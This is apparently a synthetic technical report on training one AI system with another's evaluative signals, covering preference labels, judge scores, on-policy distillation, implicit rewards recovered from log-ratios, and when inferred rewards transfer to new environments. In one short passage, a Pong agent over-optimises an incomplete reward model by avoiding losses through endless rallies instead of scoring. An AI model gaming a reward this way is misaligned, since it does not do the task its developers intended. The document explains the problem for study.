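# Using one AI system's learned reward or preferences to train another

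## Evaluative signals and the ways one AI system can pass them to another

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which a scoring rule rates the results of the system's actions and training makes highly rated actions more likely. A game comes with its own scoring rule, but nobody knows how to write one for tasks like writing a good summary or turning down a dangerous request without being rude. For these tasks, developers have instead collected human judgements and trained a network to predict them. A trained AI system can also rank and score outputs, and its judgements are cheaper. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts the 2026 price of one preference label at about a dollar or more from a human and less than a cent from an AI system. Developers therefore increasingly use one system's judgements to train another.

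An *evaluative signal* is any output or behaviour of a trained system that ranks or scores actions or texts and could therefore serve as a reward. This deliberately broad definition covers explicit verdicts that one answer is better than another. It also covers the probabilities with which a chatbot picks its next word, because they reflect what its earlier training rewarded. The *teacher* is the system that supplies the signal, and the *student* is the system that trains on it.

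The practice has three sources. Rich Caruana and his collaborators showed that one small model can learn what a large collection of models has learned, and *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) developed this idea into distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs or probabilities. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on a reward that a network had learned from human comparisons. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, kept human labels for helpfulness but used a language model, guided by a short list of written principles, to decide which of two answers was less harmful. It called this method reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Distillation has since returned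 in a form that uses techniques from reinforcement learning, and Lambert names Alibaba's Qwen3, Zhipu AI's GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro among the leading models whose makers have used its newer variants.

### Policy, reward and value

A robot is in a corridor of three squares, A, B and C, with a wall to the left of A and a charger to the right of C. It loses 1 point for each step and gains 10 for reaching the charger. These points are the *reward*. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, such as "always go right" or "toss a coin at every square". Reinforcement learning is a way to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible, usually by trying actions and making the ones that lead to more reward more frequent.

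A *value function* estimates the total future reward an agent can expect from a given situation. For the robot that always goes right, square C is worth 9 (one step, then the charger), B is worth 8 and A is worth 7. The robot that tosses a coin, and stays where it is when it bumps into the wall, needs on average 12 steps from A, 10 from B and 6 from C, so for it the squares are worth −2, 0 and 4. The reward is the same in both cases, but the values differ because value also depends on the policy.

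If an engineer moves the charger to the other end of the corridor, "Always go right" becomes useless and both sets of values favor the wrong direction. The reward is still correct, so a robot that retrains on it will learn to go left. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the general point that a reward transfers to another agent more readily than a policy does, because a slight change in the surroundings can make the policy unusable.

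The same terms apply to language models. The situation is the prompt plus the text so far, and an action is choosing the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. The policy is the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens, and therefore to whole texts. The model usually receives a reward only once, when the text is complete.

### From human comparisons to a reward model

Most people find it hard to give an answer 6.5 out of 10 and mean the same thing by it an hour later. Christiano and colleagues found comparisons much easier to get consistently, so they showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. To turn the choices into numbers they used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for deriving scores from paired comparisons. If $r(a)$ and $r(b)$ are the scores of two items, the model gives the probability that a person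 prefers $a$ as

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

If $a$ scores 2 and $b$ scores 1, the probability that $a$ is preferred to $b$ is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. Elo ratings in chess use the same principle, estimating the chance that one player beats another from the difference in their ratings.

A *reward model* is a network that learns to produce such scores from comparisons. Training begins with arbitrary scores and penalises the network by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the choice the person made. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose $a$ and 1.31 if the person chose $b$. Adjusting the network to lower the total penalty over thousands of pairs yields scores that predict human choices. The network can then score outputs that no human has looked at, which made the method practical by reducing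 the human feedback required. Christiano and colleagues needed feedback on less than 1% of their agents' interactions with the environment.

The formula uses only the difference between scores, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same 0.73, and a single score has no fixed meaning on its own. The formula also simplifies how people choose. Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 0.73 to 0.71. They also treated a clip's score as the sum of the rewards within it. *SP3O* (2026) repeats the objection that people look at where a clip ends. In the corridor, a step from B to C and a step from B to A each lower the score by 1 point, but anyone who knows where the charger is will prefer the clip that ends at C.

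### Four routes from teacher to student

The Bradley-Terry formula does not require the comparisons to come from people, so the simplest way to use a teacher is to have it supply *preference labels*. The teacher reads two outputs and picks one, a reward model learns from many such picks, and the student trains against the reward model. Each pair yields one bit of information. The teacher only has to reply in plain text, so any model that a developer can prompt can fill the role. A statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes the change as substituting an AI proxy for the probability that a human prefers one answer. This leaves open how well the proxy matches human judgement and how its bias affects the student.

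The way the teacher model is asked for a preference can affect its answer. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) gave Google's PaLM 2 model a text and two candidate summaries, then read the probabilities it assigned to replying "1" or "2". This gives a soft label, such as 0.6 against 0.4, which carries more information than a single choice but requires access to the teacher's probabilities for those two tokens. They asked each question twice, reversing the order of the candidates the second time, and averaged the results, because the order affected the choice, especially in smaller models.

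A developer can also skip the comparisons and use *direct scores*. These come from either an existing reward model or a *judge*, a language model asked to compare or score the student's outputs. In the version Lee and colleagues tested, the judge rates each text from 1 to 10, and the reward is the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. A judge that puts 0.2 on a rating of 6, 0.5 on 7 and 0.3 on 8 gives 7.1, which is then rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. The student receives one number per text. Plain-text access is again enough for a cruder version, but the teacher must be available throughout training to score every text the student writes. Direct scoring also avoids a known weakness of reward models. A reward model learns from texts the student wrote early on, and the student's later texts resemble those less and less as it changes. Lee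 and colleagues call such a reward model "stale".

One number per text is not much for a student to learn from. A student that has written a page of algebra and got the wrong answer finds out that something was wrong, but not where. This is the complaint behind Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025, which compares the situation to playing chess without a coach and hearing only who won. The remedy is to use the teacher's *token probabilities*. The student writes a text, the teacher computes how probable it would have found each token at that point, and the reward for the token is

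$$\log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(\text{token}) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(\text{token})$$

where $\pi$ stands for a model's probability for that token, given the prompt and everything the student has written so far. Suppose the student gave a token probability 0.1 and the teacher gives it 0.5: the reward is $\log 5$, or about 1.6, and training makes the token more likely. If the student gave it 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the reward is about −3.0. This is *on-policy distillation*, "on-policy" because the texts come from the student's own policy. The student receives one number per token, or considerably more if the teacher also reveals its probabilities for the tokens that the student did not choose.

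This method requires more access to the teacher, because the developer needs the teacher's probabilities for text it did not write. The two models also often have to split text into the same tokens. Where those conditions hold, the method is easy to add. Many programs for training language models already include a *KL penalty*, which grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of a *reference model*, a copy of the model from before that training. (The name comes from Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.) Thinking Machines Lab notes that replacing the reference model with the teacher can be a one-line change.

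Such a reward is dense but also local. As *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II* (2026) points out, it depends only on the prediction at a given point in the text, not on the outcome of the whole text. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a small student model treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The larger teacher's probabilities penalised the tokens that began the misleading phrases but not the wrong final answer, which was entirely predictable from the reasoning before it.

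The remaining route runs through an agent's *value function*, and researchers have studied it in games and simulated worlds. Many game-playing agents learn a value function alongside their policy, and Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues (2019), in *Distilling Policy Distillation*, used the teacher's to reward the student. For each step, the student's reward is

$$r + V_{\text{teacher}}(\text{next situation}) - V_{\text{student}}(\text{current situation})$$

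where $r$ is whatever the environment itself pays. Let the coin-tossing robot be the teacher and let a new robot stand on B. A step right costs 1 and leads to a square worth 4, for a total of 3; a step left costs 1 and leads to a square worth −2, for a total of −3. The student's own estimate for B comes off both totals and does not affect which is larger. Apart from $r$, the student receives one number per situation. The developer needs access to the inside of the teacher, because an agent's actions do not display its value estimates, and the student's situations must be ones that the teacher's value function can take as input.

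### Copying what a teacher does and pursuing what it favours

The coin-tossing robot performs poorly but can still be a useful teacher. A student that copies its policy will also toss coins and score −2 on average from square A. If it instead picks the step with the highest total of the reward and the teacher's value for the next square, it will go right every time and score 7. The student needs only a correct ranking of the squares, which the teacher's values provide even though they came from a bad policy.

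Copying trains the student to match the teacher, so a perfect copy is exactly as good as the teacher. An imperfect copy may turn out better by luck, but the training doesn't aim for that. Hinton and colleagues trained a large network that made 67 errors on a test set of handwritten digits and a small one that made 146. Another network of the small size, which also learned to match the large one's probabilities, made 74. Pursuit has no such built-in limit, because recognising good work can be easier than producing it. Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips using 900 human comparisons, collected in under an hour, although no person could have demonstrated the movement with that body. A single AI system can also be better at judging work than at producing it. Lee and colleagues improved a student using scores from the same model the student started as.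 How far pursuit can improve a student depends on whether the teacher can still reliably judge work better than its own.

Preference labels, direct scores and value functions all give the student something to pursue. The teacher's token probabilities also enter training as a reward, but the average of that reward over the student's own tokens is the negative of the KL divergence between student and teacher. This average is never above zero and reaches zero only when the two models' probabilities agree, so a student that fully maximises the reward becomes a copy of the teacher. For the student to surpass the teacher, the developer has to change the reward. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) measures what distinguishes the teacher from a reference model, a quantity known as the *implicit reward*, and gives it extra weight. It reports a student that surpassed every one of the same-sized specialist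 teachers it learned from. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, add that too much extra weight is associated with worse performance.

### What it means for a signal to keep its meaning

An evaluative signal *keeps its meaning* if a student that pursues it gets better by the standard that the signal's makers trained it to represent. For a reward model built from human comparisons of summaries, the standard is what people prefer in a summary. Testing whether a signal has kept its meaning requires checking the student against the standard independently, with new human raters or, in a game, with the true points. A rising score is not enough, because the test is whether the score still reflects the standard. A close resemblance between student and teacher is not enough either. By this definition, a teacher that learned a bad standard can still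 pass it on intact.

An evaluative signal can lose meaning when one system passes it to another, because the evidence about the teacher fits several rewards. A robot that always goes right may have learned to reach a charger on that side or merely to move right, and its behaviour will show which only when somebody moves the charger. Arora and Doshi note that even a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour.

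Evaluative information can also be lost when the student is trained on the teacher's signal in situations where that signal is unreliable. On-policy distillation runs this risk by design because it applies the teacher's signal to texts the teacher would not have written. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) argues for testing the teacher's reliability on those texts. Song and Zheng cite evidence from mathematical reasoning that a teacher becomes less accurate at completing a solution the more of it the student has already written.

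A student can *over-optimise* an imperfect reward, pursuing it so far that the score keeps rising while true quality falls. In an experiment on the video game Pong, Christiano and colleagues stopped collecting comparisons early in training, and the reward model captured only part of the game's true reward. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to endlessly repeating rallies.

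Finally, the signal can carry unintended preferences, such as a judge's tendency to favor whichever answer comes first or, as several studies cited by Lambert have found, its own answers. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data are noisy but not very biased, while AI preference data are the reverse. Noise tends to average out over many labels, but a bias that recurs in every label keeps pushing the student in the same direction.

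## Theory: recovering a reward from a trained model's behaviour

Many rewards can explain the same behaviour, but a language model's reward is often easier to recover because developers tend to keep the reference model and many train with a KL penalty. With this penalty, a reward of zero would leave the model unchanged, so any change in its probabilities is evidence about the reward. If training reaches its optimum, these changes determine the reward up to its scale and an additive constant for each prompt.

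### The best policy under a KL penalty

Take a single prompt and let $y$ stand for a possible answer. The reference model gives it probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, and its reward is $r(y)$. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ that makes this quantity as large as possible:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. The developer chooses $\beta$, a positive number that sets how strongly to penalize this divergence.

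Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out a derivation of the optimum that needs only some algebra and one fact about KL divergence. Since $r(y)$ is the same as $\beta \log \exp(r(y)/\beta)$, the two sums combine into one:

$$-\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp(r(y)/\beta)}$$

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the terms under the fraction line do not add up to 1. Call their total $Z$, and divide each of them by it:

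$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

$\pi^*$ is now a proper probability distribution, and the quantity to maximise becomes $\beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. $Z$ does not depend on the policy $\pi$, so training can improve only the second term. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, which is the reference probability times the exponential of the reward divided by $\beta$, normalised.

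Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and the prompt has three possible answers, poor, fair and good, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The exponentials of the rewards are 1, 2.718 and 7.389. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.5, 0.815 and 1.478, which sum to $Z = 2.793$. Dividing each product by $Z$ gives the probabilities that the trained model, here the teacher, assigns to the three answers.

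| Answer | Reward | Reference | Teacher | Log-ratio of teacher to reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0 | 0.500 | 0.179 | −1.027 |
| Fair | 1 | 0.300 | 0.292 | −0.027 |
| Good | 2 | 0.200 | 0.529 | 0.973 |

The teacher still gives the poor answer almost a fifth of the time because of the penalty. A policy that always gave the good answer would get an average reward of 2, but subtracting its penalty of 1.61 would leave 0.39, which is worse than the 0.70 the unchanged reference model gets. The teacher gets an average reward of 1.35 and a penalty of 0.32, which leaves 1.03.

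### Reading the reward back

Taking the logarithm of the formula for $\pi^*$ and rearranging it gives the reward in terms of the two models:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \frac{r(y)}{\beta} - \log Z$$

In the example, $\log Z$ is 1.027, and the last column of the table is the rewards 0, 1 and 2 with 1.027 subtracted from each. Anyone who can query both models for their probabilities can compute that column without seeing the reward.

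*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a proof by calculus that shows more clearly why this works. At the optimum, the reward minus $\beta$ times the log-ratio must be the same for every answer. If it were higher for one answer than for another, shifting a little probability from the second to the first would improve the training objective, so training would not be finished. In the table, this difference is 1.027 in every row.

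The log-ratio leaves out the constant, so it cannot show whether a good answer to one prompt is better than a good answer to another. Rewards of 10, 11 and 12 would have produced exactly the same teacher. This is harmless for training, because a model does not choose its prompts. Rafailov and colleagues treat two rewards as equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt, and prove that equivalent rewards lead to the same optimal policy and, under the Bradley-Terry formula, the same predicted preferences.

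The identity lets a developer train a language model directly on human comparisons, using the log-ratio in place of a reward model. This works because the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two scores, so the constant cancels. To use a finished model as a teacher, a developer instead calculates the reward from that model's log-ratio. Zhu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, compared a small model before and after preference training and trained a larger model to reproduce the change. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, used the log-ratio as a reward for text the student wrote itself.

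The log-ratio of a whole text is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens, so the recovered reward is already divided among the tokens. Suppose the poor answer begins with "No" and the other two with "Yes". The reference model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.821, a log-ratio of 0.496. The remaining tokens add 0.477 for the good answer and subtract 0.523 for the fair one, which gives the same totals as before, 0.973 and −0.027. According to *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026), if the teacher is optimal, each token's log-ratio measures how far that token improves on the prospects just before it. An arbitrary model's probabilities need not have this property.

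In practice, Feng and colleagues credit each token with its own log-ratio and ignore the log-ratios of later tokens. This credit is correct if the teacher is optimal and writes the rest of the text. During training, however, the student writes the rest, and it may continue a good opening badly.

### Copying the teacher or pursuing its reward

Suppose a developer uses this teacher to train a student that initially gives the poor, fair and good answers with probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The student's average reward is 1.40, slightly higher than the teacher's 1.35. Training the student to imitate the teacher lowers its probability of giving the good answer from 0.6 to 0.529.

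Feng and colleagues blame this kind of loss on the teacher's final policy, which mixes what reinforcement learning taught the model with the model's own limitations. The log-ratio subtracts what the teacher already preferred before that training. They have the student maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi_T(y)}{\pi_{T\text{ref}}(y)} \;-\; \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_S)$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher, $\pi_{T\text{ref}}$ is the teacher before its reinforcement learning, $\pi_S$ is the student as it was at the start, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the student's penalty. The objective has the same form as the one the teacher was optimal for, so it has the same kind of solution: the student's starting probability times $\exp(r/\alpha\beta)$, normalised. The constant $\log Z$ drops out in the normalising.

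With $\alpha$ at 1, the student ends at 0.039, 0.105 and 0.856. Its average reward rises to 1.82, well above that of the teacher whose training supplied the signal. The signal has kept its meaning, in this report's sense, as it must in an ideal case like this one. In Feng and colleagues' experiments on competition mathematics, students that already outscored the teacher also improved.

### On-policy distillation as reinforcement learning

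The average reward in on-policy distillation is $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_T)$, which is why its student ends up as a copy of the teacher. *Learning beyond Teacher* shows how this relates to the recovered reward. Adding and subtracting $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ inside the average changes nothing, and splits it in two:

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_T) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi_T(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \;-\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

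The right-hand side is reinforcement learning with the implicit reward and a KL penalty whose weight is exactly 1. Any model can serve as the reference, since it cancels out. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* leaves out the reference model, so the reward is the teacher's log-probability alone and an entropy bonus replaces the KL penalty. Entropy measures how evenly the student spreads its probability over the possible tokens.

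So imitation and pursuit can produce different students even with the same reward and penalty weight. In the example, both use the log-ratios −1.027, −0.027 and 0.973 as the reward, with a penalty weight of 1. Distillation penalises distance from the teacher's reference model, so the student ends with a probability of 0.529 on the good answer wherever it started. Feng and colleagues' method penalises distance from the student's own starting point, and the student ends with a probability of 0.856 on that answer.

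### The scaling factor

Once distillation is in this form, a developer can change the balance between reward and penalty. *Learning beyond Teacher* multiplies the reward by a scaling factor $\lambda$ and leaves the penalty as it is. The optimum is then proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_T(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

With a factor of 0, the student's target is the reference model, and with a factor of 1 it is the teacher. Factors between 0 and 1 interpolate between the two, and factors above 1 extrapolate past the teacher. If the teacher was trained from the reference model, the target equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(\lambda r(y)/\beta)$ up to a constant. This is the policy the teacher would have reached with a penalty of $\beta/\lambda$, so a factor of 2 corresponds to retraining the teacher with half the penalty.

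The same objective has another form that shows what the reference model does:

$$(\lambda-1)\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi_T(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \;-\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_T)$$

The reference now appears only in the first term, which vanishes in ordinary distillation ($\lambda = 1$), so the choice of reference makes no difference there. For any other value of $\lambda$, the reference determines the direction in which the student departs from the teacher.

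In the example, the student's starting model is a bad substitute for the teacher's earlier version, though it is the obvious one when developers don't have that version. Relative to the student's starting model, the teacher's log-ratios are −0.111 for the poor answer, 0.378 for the fair one and −0.126 for the good one, so the best answer now has the lowest reward. The next table gives the probability of the good answer at the optimum.

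| Scaling factor | Reference: teacher before its training | Reference: student at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.353 | 0.567 |
| 1 | 0.529 | 0.529 |
| 1.25 | 0.612 | 0.509 |
| 2 | 0.801 | 0.443 |

The log-ratio against the wrong reference is the sum of two parts. The first is the log-ratio against the right reference, which contains the reward. The second compares the teacher's earlier version with the student's, and reflects only how the two models differed before the teacher learned from the reward. For the good answer, the second part is −1.099, which more than cancels the 0.973 from the reward. *D^2-OPD* (Fang, Wang and Pei, 2026) gives a two-token example in which the log-ratios against the two references point in opposite directions.

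*Learning beyond Teacher* calls using the teacher's own earlier version as the reference "reward correction". This takes extra computation when the teacher is larger than the student, because the larger reference model must score every text. How much harm the substitute does in real models is less clear than in the example. *Learning beyond Teacher* found that a factor of 1.25 beat ordinary distillation even with the student as the reference, and that correction helped further. Fang and colleagues used the same teacher on a student that had only been pretrained, and the same method did worse than ordinary distillation.

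Even with the right reference, a large factor $\lambda$ makes training noisier. Many implementations estimate the reward at each point from the single token the student sampled. *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the variance of this estimate contains a term that grows with $(\lambda-1)^2$ and generally remains even when the student matches the teacher. Raising $\lambda$ from 1.25 to 2 multiplies that term by 16. Fang and colleagues tried factors of 1, 1.25 and 2 on one pair of models, with a single training run for each, and the average scores across three mathematics contests were 26.1, 32.1 and 23.3 respectively.

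### Where the recovered reward departs from the real one

For any two models that can produce the same texts, the algebra returns the reward for which the later model would have been optimal. *Learning beyond Teacher* points out that the two models can differ in size, and that the later one need not have been trained from the other with reinforcement learning. Whether the result is the reward that actually trained the teacher depends on having the right reference model, and on several other conditions that real training only partly meets.

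The least serious problem is that $\beta$ is usually unknown. A teacher trained on rewards of 0, 2 and 4 with a $\beta$ of 2 would be identical to the one in the example, and Feng and colleagues note that neither the size of the reward nor $\beta$ can be recovered from the two checkpoints (the saved copies from before and after training). The developer can still recover the ranking of the answers and the relative gaps between them, but can't know in advance how strong the student's penalty should be. If the teacher had trained on the original rewards with a $\beta$ of 0.5, its log-ratios would be twice as far apart, and the same student with the same $\alpha$ would end with a probability of 0.951 for the good answer instead of 0.856.

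Zhu and colleagues observe that the solution depends only on the ratio between the teacher's penalty and the student's, so there is only one number to tune. Feng and colleagues adjust this number, $\alpha$, during training. They raise it by 1% when the average log-ratio on the student's likely tokens is positive, lower it by 1% when the average is negative, and keep it between 0.5 and 2.5. This keeps the signal balanced but does not recover the reward's original scale.

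Stopping training before the optimum causes a more serious error. Training moves the log-ratios unevenly, because a model gets few chances to learn about answers it seldom gives. If every log-ratio moved the same fraction of the way to its optimal value, the recovered reward would only be smaller. Suppose the reference probabilities had been 0.50, 0.48 and 0.02, and the model had one adjustable score per answer. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, a small first step changes each score in proportion to the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward, here 0.52. The fair answer's score then rises nearly eight times as much as the good one's. A developer who stopped there and read off the log-ratios would conclude that the fair answer was the best.

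*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) gives a general formula for a policy that is not optimal. $\beta$ times the log-ratio equals the reward minus a constant, plus a sum of errors, one for each step of the text. Each error is the difference between the value the policy implicitly gives a step and the value it should have given, based on the reward and what comes next. The errors are all zero at the optimum. Before that, they can be positive or negative, and the two models' probabilities are not enough to separate them from the reward. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) makes the related point that the log-ratio gives only differences between the values of actions, and that these differences need not be consistent from one step to the next in a partly trained policy.

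The derivation also assumes that the model generates all of the text, but an agent that runs a search or calls another program gets back results it did not choose. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) shows that when these results are partly random, the values of the intermediate situations no longer cancel when the steps are added up, so the log-ratios do not recover the exact reward the teacher received. They leave out luck, meaning how much better or worse each result was than the agent could have expected. An agent that searched sensibly and found nothing therefore still gets credit for the search. Leaving out luck may well be preferable for judging decisions.

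Tokens that are improbable under both models pose a different problem, because a log-ratio measures relative change and ignores absolute change. A token whose probability rose from 0.00001 to 0.0001 during the teacher's training gets a reward of 2.3, the same as one that rose from 0.05 to 0.5. The teacher hardly ever wrote the rarer token, so training barely tested whether it was any good, and the tenfold increase may be a side effect of changes made for other reasons. Feng and colleagues warn that a student with too weak a penalty can drift into such regions, where the log-ratio is large but no longer reliable. *Learning beyond Teacher* suggests that a similar problem may explain the instability it reports at a factor of 1.5, with the student favouring tokens whose log-ratios are too high because of some bias.

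A test on the teacher's own texts would probably miss the problem. Fang and colleagues prove that errors in the signal can dominate what the student learns even when their average, weighted by how often the teacher uses each token, is tiny. For example, if the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.001 and that token's log-ratio is too high by 6.9, while every other token's is correct, the average squared error is only about 0.05. But at a scaling factor of 2, the error multiplies the token's weight by about 1,000, and the student's target gives the token a probability of one half.

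They address this by capping the target's KL divergence from the teacher at each point in the text, whatever the log-ratios are. With a cap of 1, the value they used for two of their three pairs of models, the same token could get a probability of at most about 0.25. The cap limits the effect of false rewards, but it limits the effect of true ones in the same way.

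## Theory: when a reward keeps its meaning for a different learner

A student may have a different body, tools or surroundings from its teacher. Russell argues that a reward transfers more readily than a policy, which is a reason to give the student the teacher's reward despite these differences. Arora and Doshi add that if the student meets new kinds of situations, a developer can probably just extend the reward to cover them, but may have to discard a copied policy.

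This argument is sound for the reward that defines the task, such as −1 for each step and 10 for reaching the charger. But a student usually receives a reward that a developer has inferred from a teacher instead. Many rewards fit the same teacher equally well, and some of them stop working when the environment changes.

### Additions that leave the best policy unchanged

Many agents *discount* future reward. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, a point earned one step later counts as 0.9 points now. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out what a developer can add to a reward without changing which policies are best. Choose any number $\Phi(s)$, called a *potential*, for each situation $s$, with zero for situations where the task is over. The new reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$ is

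$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

This is *potential shaping*. The agent gains a situation's potential when it arrives and loses it when it leaves. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) explain in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that over a whole run these gains and losses cancel, leaving only the potential of the starting point. No action can change the starting point, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

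The corridor with the charger has no discount, so $\gamma$ is 1. If the potentials are the coin-tossing robot's values (−2 for A, 0 for B and 4 for C), the three steps from A to the charger give rewards of 1, 3 and 5. The total is 9 instead of 7, and every other route from A to the charger also gains 2. If the potentials are instead the values of the robot that always goes right (7, 8 and 9), each step right gives 0 and each step left gives −2, except that bumping into the wall gives −1. A student can then choose correctly by looking only one step ahead. A teacher's value function can therefore speed up learning without changing the goal. Even a bad teacher's values leave the goal unchanged, though they may slow the student down.

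The old values cannot replace the true reward. If the student receives only the changes in potential, every route to the charger earns the same total, however long it takes. If it receives the value of each square it enters, it can keep earning 8 and 9 by moving back and forth between B and C, and it has no reason to go to the charger, where the rewards stop. The old values also mislead a student without the true reward once the charger has moved, but adding the changes in potential to the true reward is still safe.

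### What a teacher's behaviour leaves open

For a language model answering a single prompt, the log-ratio leaves one constant unknown. When an agent acts over many steps, there is an unknown number for every situation. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove this for agents that maximise reward plus an entropy bonus of weight $\lambda$, which is the same as a KL penalty towards choosing every action equally often. Pick any value function $v$ at all. Exactly one reward makes the observed policy $\pi$ optimal and $v$ its value function:

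$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,v(s')$$

Here $T(s'|s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in situation $s$ leads to $s'$, and these probabilities are called the *dynamics* of the world. In the corridor, the reward has six numbers, one for each of the two actions in each of the three squares. The policy gives only three independent numbers, because the two probabilities in each square must add up to 1, so three of the reward numbers remain free.

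The rewards that fit differ by potential shaping, averaged over where each action leads. This difference is harmless in the teacher's own world but may matter in another, because the formula ties the shaping to the action rather than to the resulting move. Suppose a developer records the shaped corridor reward by button: 0 for pressing "right" and −2 for pressing "left", or −1 at the wall. Then an engineer crosses the wires, so that each button moves the robot the other way. A student that trains on the true reward learns to press "left", but one that trains on the recorded reward keeps pressing "right", rolls to the wall and stays there, because pressing "left" until it reached the charger would lose it 5 points.

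Rewards that depend on the outcome of an action create a further ambiguity. Suppose an agent can choose between a gamble, which leads to a good or a bad state with equal chance, and a safe action, which always gives a reward of 0.9. An outcome-blind reward gives 1 for the gamble whatever happens, while an outcome-based reward gives 2 for the good state and 0 for the bad one. The gamble's average reward is 1 in both cases, so both produce the same teacher, and watching it cannot reveal which reward it was trained on. If the bad state then becomes 90% likely, the gamble's average reward is still 1 under the outcome-blind reward, so a student will take it, but only 0.2 under the outcome-based reward, so a student will choose the safe action.

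Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, for any choice of expected rewards in the new world, some reward function produces them wherever the dynamics have changed and still fits the teacher perfectly in the old world. In the example, let $x$ and $y$ be the payments for the good and bad states. The teacher's behaviour requires $0.5x + 0.5y = 1$, but the gamble's value in the new world, $0.1x + 0.9y$, can still be any number. Payments of 8.5 and −6.5, for instance, meet the requirement but make the gamble worth −5 in the new world.

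Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two rewards rank all policies identically in a given world exactly when they differ only by shaping, redistribution and a positive scale factor. A *redistribution* is their term for a change that keeps each action's expected reward the same. Shaping and redistribution depend on the world's discount factor and dynamics, so rewards that agree in one world can disagree in another.

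### Small changes in the world or in the discount

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that after any change in the dynamics, however small, the rewards that fit a teacher can differ as much as any two rewards can. The result covers all the standard models of how an agent's behaviour depends on its reward. Skalse and Abate had presumed in 2023 that a nearly identical world would cause almost no trouble, but the 2024 proof shows that this is not guaranteed.

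If the chance of the bad state rises only from 50% to 51%, the gamble's expected reward can still fall to 0.2, but only if the good state gives a reward of 41 and the bad state −39. A smaller change requires more extreme rewards. The theorem describes the worst case, and a learning method biased toward small or simple rewards might never produce such extreme ones. Skalse and Abate note that if the true reward is probably simple and the method searches for simple rewards, a guarantee only needs to cover the simple ones.

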